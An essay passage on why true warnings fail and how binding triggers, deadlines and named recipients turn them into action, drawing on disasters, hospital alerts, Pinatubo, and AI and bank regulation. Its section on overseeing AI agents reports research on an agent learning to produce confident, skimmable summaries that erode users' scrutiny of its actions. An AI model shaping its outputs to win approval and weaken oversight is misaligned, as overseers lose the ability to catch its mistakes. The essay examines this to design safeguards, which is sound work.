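This comparison supports acting on most of the warnings in these cases, and it does not require anyone to have foreseen the disaster. The Patriot crew could have restarted their system in only 90 seconds. OpenAI could have postponed an update that few people were waiting for, and Australian ministers could have asked whether their scheme was lawful before it began. The comparison favoured inaction in Petrov's case, because acting on a false alarm might have started a nuclear war.

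The Challenger decision is harder to judge. Waiting for a warmer day would have been a small sacrifice compared with seven lives, but Mulloy had a point when he said that a permanent limit of 53°F might prevent launches until April. A manager who was as cautious about every doubt about every part of the shuttle might never have launched it. This justifies his questions about Thiokol's proposed limit more than it justifies keeping the dispute from his superiors, whom he could have told in a telephone call of a few minutes.

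Successful warnings are also missing from the record, because they tend to leave nothing to investigate. If the Patriot crew had restarted their battery on 24 February, no one would have written a report about it. Petrov's case is biased in a different way, since he became famous for disbelieving an alarm that proved false, and an officer who doubted a real alarm would be remembered very differently.

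Four disasters and a near miss prove that a true and timely warning from a qualified person is not always enough. They cannot show how often people ignore good warnings or whether disclosure usually fails, or prove that a better chart or a more precise message would have changed the decision. The documents do show some of the ways warnings fail, through the missing number, the omitted flights and the false account given to the Ombudsman. A hospital can look for these faults in its own warnings without knowing how common they are elsewhere, for example by checking whether its drift alerts specify how large a change is dangerous and what physicians should do about it.

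## Rules and procedures that turn a warning into action

People often have good grounds for dismissing an alarm, because most alarms about rare harms are false. Suppose the heart failure clinic buys a monitor that checks every decision about a patient and raises an alarm if the decision looks harmful. One decision in 100 really is harmful. The monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful decisions (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of harmless ones alone (its specificity). For 1,000 decisions, that gives:

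| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful decision | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless decision | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ 108 = 8 per cent

A physician would soon notice that most alarms are false, although a flagged decision is about 74 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one.

A more sensitive monitor would barely help. Even if it flagged 99 per cent of harmful decisions, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Raising the specificity to 99 per cent would help much more, because false alarms would fall from 99 to about 10, and 48 per cent of alarms would be real. The clinic could get a similar result from the original monitor by using it only for a group of patients for whom one decision in ten is harmful, because half of the alarms would then be real.

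### How often physicians override drug alerts

Many hospital systems interrupt a physician who prescribes two drugs that may interact badly. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Physicians overrode 92 per cent of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 per cent, and that overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss alerts that could prevent harm. The same paper cites evidence linking decision support to reductions of up to 81 per cent in inpatient medication errors, so switching the alerts off would be a poor solution.

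A physician who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons physicians gave for overriding were that they would, as recommended, monitor the patient (33 per cent) or adjust the dose (27 per cent). If they did what they said, they followed the advice in about three of every five overrides. However, they gave these reasons while trying to get past a message, and the count does not show what they did afterwards.

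Alerts can also be correct but useless. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes of overrides. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, reviewers judged most of one system's alerts correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. For example, a physician who already tests a patient's potassium every morning gains nothing from a warning that two drugs may raise it.

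Physicians override alerts less often when the alerts apply to fewer patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers, for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Physicians overrode 37 per cent of these alerts. The override rate, calculated from the paper's figures, was 60 per cent when the patient had already taken such a painkiller and 4 per cent otherwise. Physicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it safely.

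The two sets of alerts differ in much more than number, so this comparison does not test what happens when a hospital reduces its alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment* describes a system that made some checks available only when a physician pressed a button, and suggests that this might reduce excessive alerts. But a physician who never presses the button will not see warnings from those checks, even when they matter.

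### What a binding procedure contains

The hospital's quarterly test of its admission records, which fails if more than six of 100 lack an admission, does not specify what anyone must do about a failure. A binding rule might read:

*If more than six of the 100 records lack an admission, the data manager tells the patient safety officer the same day. From the next working day, physicians ask every patient within 24 points of the cut-off about admissions elsewhere. If the records are not repaired within 14 days, the clinic stops using the ranking. Only the patient safety officer may postpone this. She must write down her reason and a new date.*

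The rule names a recipient because people who receive a general warning can each assume that someone else will deal with it. Its trigger, "more than six", is agreed in advance so that nobody has to argue about whether a bad result is serious. The Patriot warning about "very long run times" had no such number.

With the deadline, the clinic stops using the faulty ranking unless somebody gives a reason to continue, so nobody has to persuade a manager to stop it. The patient safety officer needs the authority to enforce the deadline, since otherwise she could only forward the warning to someone who might ignore it.

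Requiring a written reason makes postponement slightly harder and lets an auditor count postponements. As the Medina figures show, a reason may reveal little if nobody checks it, so the officer must also set a new date. The officer's pay and targets should not depend on how many patients the clinic treats, so the head of cardiology may be a poor choice if his department's budget depends on the clinic.

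### Signposts and prepared actions

Organisations can prepare such rules for many assumptions at once. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change of plan, then identify those that could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each of these they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that the assumption has become more or less vulnerable.

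They also prepare two kinds of action. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case it does. The hospital could sign a long contract with the insurer that supplies claims records as a shaping action, and train physicians to take a full admission history themselves as a hedge.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. A vendor's statement that its tool still works well meets neither condition, while a comparison of hospital records with insurance claims comes much closer. Some assumptions have no such signpost. Army planners considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper, but found no single event that would prove this was happening, so they could only decide how many smaller signs would be enough.

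Planners decide whether an action can wait for a signpost by estimating how soon the assumption might fail, how much warning they would get and how long the action would take. Suppose the insurer must give 60 days' notice before it stops supplying records, and the hospital needs 120 days to arrange another source. Waiting for the notice would leave a 60-day gap in the supply of records, so the hospital should start now. Asking patients about other admissions can wait, because physicians can start doing so within a day.

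Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with the oil company Shell, drawing on a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners saw that prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europe dropped an informal 35 per cent limit on Soviet supplies. They looked for signposts, including politicians who might lead such a change, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one. Shell also hedged by reducing the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

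One company's success does not show that the method works, because other companies may have chosen signposts just as carefully and learned nothing from them. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's value. They judged theirs a success because planners found it useful, which is a much weaker standard than whether it improved decisions.

### The alert levels at Mount Pinatubo

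In 1991 scientists in the Philippines linked warnings about Mount Pinatubo to the evacuation of specific areas. The volcano had not erupted for about 500 years when it began to emit steam and shake that spring. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, explains that the scientists could not promise to predict an eruption, so they introduced five alert levels that described how restless the volcano was. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 meant one was possible within 24 hours. Each bulletin gave the alert level and a danger zone around the summit.

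| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Radius of the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No scheme yet | 10 km |
| 13 May | 2 | 10 km |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km |
| 15 June (main eruption) | 5 | 40 km |

The scientists recommended evacuation, but local officials and disaster councils ordered it, usually soon after the scientists announced a zone. More than 60,000 people fled before the worst of the eruption. *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs*, a fact sheet from the US Geological Survey, says the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives and at least $250 million in property. The agency helped make these forecasts, so it is not neutral. It concedes that some people might have left without the forecasts because the steam and earthquakes had frightened them.

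Even this successful procedure was slow. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports a survey of 234 people from the danger zones. An evacuation order reached 86 per cent of them, but three in ten of those it reached received it two or more days after officials issued it. All but five of those surveyed eventually left, but only 58 per cent left when and as advised. Others delayed because they had crops to harvest, had no transport or thought the eruption would not reach them.

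Punongbayan and colleagues worried that a premature warning would force people from their homes for nothing and make them distrust the next one. They later thought they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up preparations.

A rough calculation supports them. The USGS puts the cost of evacuating, housing and feeding people at about $40 million, and says that cost-benefit studies have valued a life at between $100,000 and $1 million. At the lower value, saving 5,000 lives and $250 million in property was worth $750 million. An evacuation would then be worthwhile if the chance of an eruption exceeded:

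$40 million ÷ $750 million = 5 per cent

At the higher value, the figure is below 1 per cent, so evacuating on an alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being right would have been reasonable.

This calculation leaves out some of the harm from evacuation. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reports that 353 of the 717 deaths resulting from the eruption were from diseases at evacuation centres. The ADRC, an Asian disaster-reduction centre, estimates that caring for evacuees cost at least $93 million in 1991 and 1992, including camps and relocation centres. Neither figure applies directly to a false alarm, because the eruption destroyed villages and left many people with no home to return to. But a hospital or government that counted only transport would underestimate the harm and expense an evacuation can cause.

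In July 1992 the scientists raised the alert to level 5 because lava was forming a dome in the crater, but kept the danger zone at 10 kilometres. Some officials remembered what level 5 had meant in 1991 and mistakenly ordered people to leave villages beyond that zone. Tayag and colleagues found that 8 per cent of 130 people surveyed between 10 and 20 kilometres from the summit had received such an order. One community sent its women, children, elderly and sick to evacuation centres, where they stayed for about three months. Level 5 had covered both a huge explosion and a slow flow of lava, so the scientists redefined levels 4 and 5 to distinguish them.

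### Duties to disclose and duties to act

A legal duty to disclose a system's weaknesses does not require anyone to respond to them. The HTI-1 rule required developers to provide information about their tools, and the FDA's test is whether a physician could review a recommendation, but neither required a hospital to stop using a bad tool.

The EU's AI Act contains some duties to act, which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. She must also be able to remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The article does not specify when she must intervene.

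Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems work. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform its provider and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

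The duty to suspend is the closest of these to a pre-agreed trigger, but "reason to consider" is open to dispute. An organisation that never defined a bad result can claim it had no reason for concern. If it had defined one in writing as "more than six of 100 records", exceeding that number would be evidence against it. The law may therefore give cautious companies a motive to avoid clear thresholds, unless regulators treat the absence of thresholds as a failure to monitor.

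Nobody has yet had to comply with these high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. There is therefore no enforcement record for judging whether they work.

US banks have a longer history with such rules. In 2011 regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on the models banks use. The Federal Reserve described its guiding principle as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence. New guidance replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

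The full text of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge and includes more parts of a good procedure than the three EU articles.

| Part of a procedure | EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | US bank guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | People assigned to oversight | Clear roles for each stage of a model's life |
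| Trigger | "Reason to consider" that there is a risk | Performance thresholds that the bank sets itself |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | None |
| Authority to stop | Yes | Enough standing to bring about changes |
| Written reason for overriding | None | Documentation can track responses and exceptions |
| Recipient who does not gain | None | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Binding | Yes, once the duties apply | No |

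However, the guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, but not merely because a bank skipped a recommended step. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds that the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

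On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems. The framework imposes no new requirements, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says that banks should consider having procedures to suspend an AI system or reverse its harmful actions. Examiners will also look at who monitors a system and who is accountable for it, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*.

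Regulators can influence banks without binding rules. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that US regulators have been asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems. A bank without an answer may well prepare one before its next examination. But this influence depends partly on what examiners can do about a bad answer. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the regulators to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers.

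### When the overseer can no longer oversee

Authority to stop a system is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent may produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and repeatedly ask its user for approval. Users grow tired and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also practise the underlying task less, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times she has to take over.

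Mitchell and colleagues describe how the decline in users' scrutiny could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent learns to write more summaries like these, and they make the next user less likely to look for problems.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research and report no new experiment. Some of the evidence is less clear than they suggest. For example, colonoscopy studies have mixed results on whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI. Mitchell and colleagues expect some readers to object that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect more difficulty, but it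 does not show that people will fail to adapt.

Many proposed safeguards do not rely on the overseer noticing her own decline. Organisations can require breaks, rotate staff between tasks and ensure that the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. They can also plant known errors to check whether the overseer finds them. Suppose a hospital plants ten errors a month, and anyone who finds fewer than five has to take a break from reviewing. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, while one who catches 30 per cent would fail 85 per cent of the time. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, and the hospital would have to remove each one before it could affect a patient.

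### Triggers that people set off or avoid

An automatic trigger gives power to anyone who can set it off. If the clinic's ranking is suspended when admissions are missing from the records, a rival vendor with access to those records could delete some to force a suspension. False information can also set off a trigger without anyone intending it. Before the Pinatubo evacuation, a popular radio announcer claimed that the volcano would erupt within 72 hours and cited the volcano scientists as his source. None of their alert levels mentioned 72 hours, so anyone who checked the claim against them could have found the mistake.

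The hospital can reduce this risk by responding in stages. Asking patients about other admissions takes little effort and is easy to stop, so one bad sample is enough to justify it. Before suspending the ranking, the hospital could require confirmation from a source that the adversary does not control, such as calls to the patients. The clinic has time for this when a problem develops over months, but people near a volcano may not.

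People who would lose from an alarm have an incentive to keep the measurement just below the trigger. Random sampling makes this difficult. If exactly 6 per cent of the hospital's records lacked an admission, a random sample of 100 would have a 39 per cent chance of containing more than six of them and triggering an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm in four quarterly samples would be 86 per cent. Someone who wanted to avoid an alarm would have to keep the true share of faulty records well below 6 per cent, which would also protect patients. At the 3 per cent that the data manager originally found, a false alarm would occur about once in eight years.

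Sampling does not help if the measure itself is wrong. A vendor could make sure that every admission appears in the records while the tool gives each one the wrong number of points. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with measures of human attention, such as how long a reviewer spends on each case. Reviewers who know about the measure can leave a page open without reading it, and managers can misuse the data to judge reviewers' performance. A second measure makes gaming harder but adds work and false alarms.

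Stopping a system can also do harm. Suppose a working tool helps the clinic prevent ten emergency admissions a month, a faulty one only two, and ranking by hand seven. Suspending a working tool costs three admissions a month, while leaving a faulty one in use costs five. If p is the probability that the tool is faulty, suspension is better when:

5 × p > 3 × (1 − p), or p > 37.5 per cent

An alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time therefore does not justify suspending the tool. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy raises an alarm, the probability that the problem is real rises to 45 per cent, and suspension becomes the better choice. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the second check would confirm 8.1 of the nine real alarms and 9.9 of the 99 false ones. If both checks tend to make the same mistakes, the probability is below 45 per cent.

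The hospital can reduce the harm from suspending the tool by having physicians practise ranking patients by hand. If they could then prevent nine admissions a month instead of seven, suspending the tool wrongly would lead to only one extra admission a month, and suspension would be worthwhile when the probability of a real problem exceeded 12.5 per cent. Practice would also help physicians notice when the tool's ranking was wrong. But it takes time from patients, which may be hard to spare in a hospital that bought the tool because it had too few physicians.
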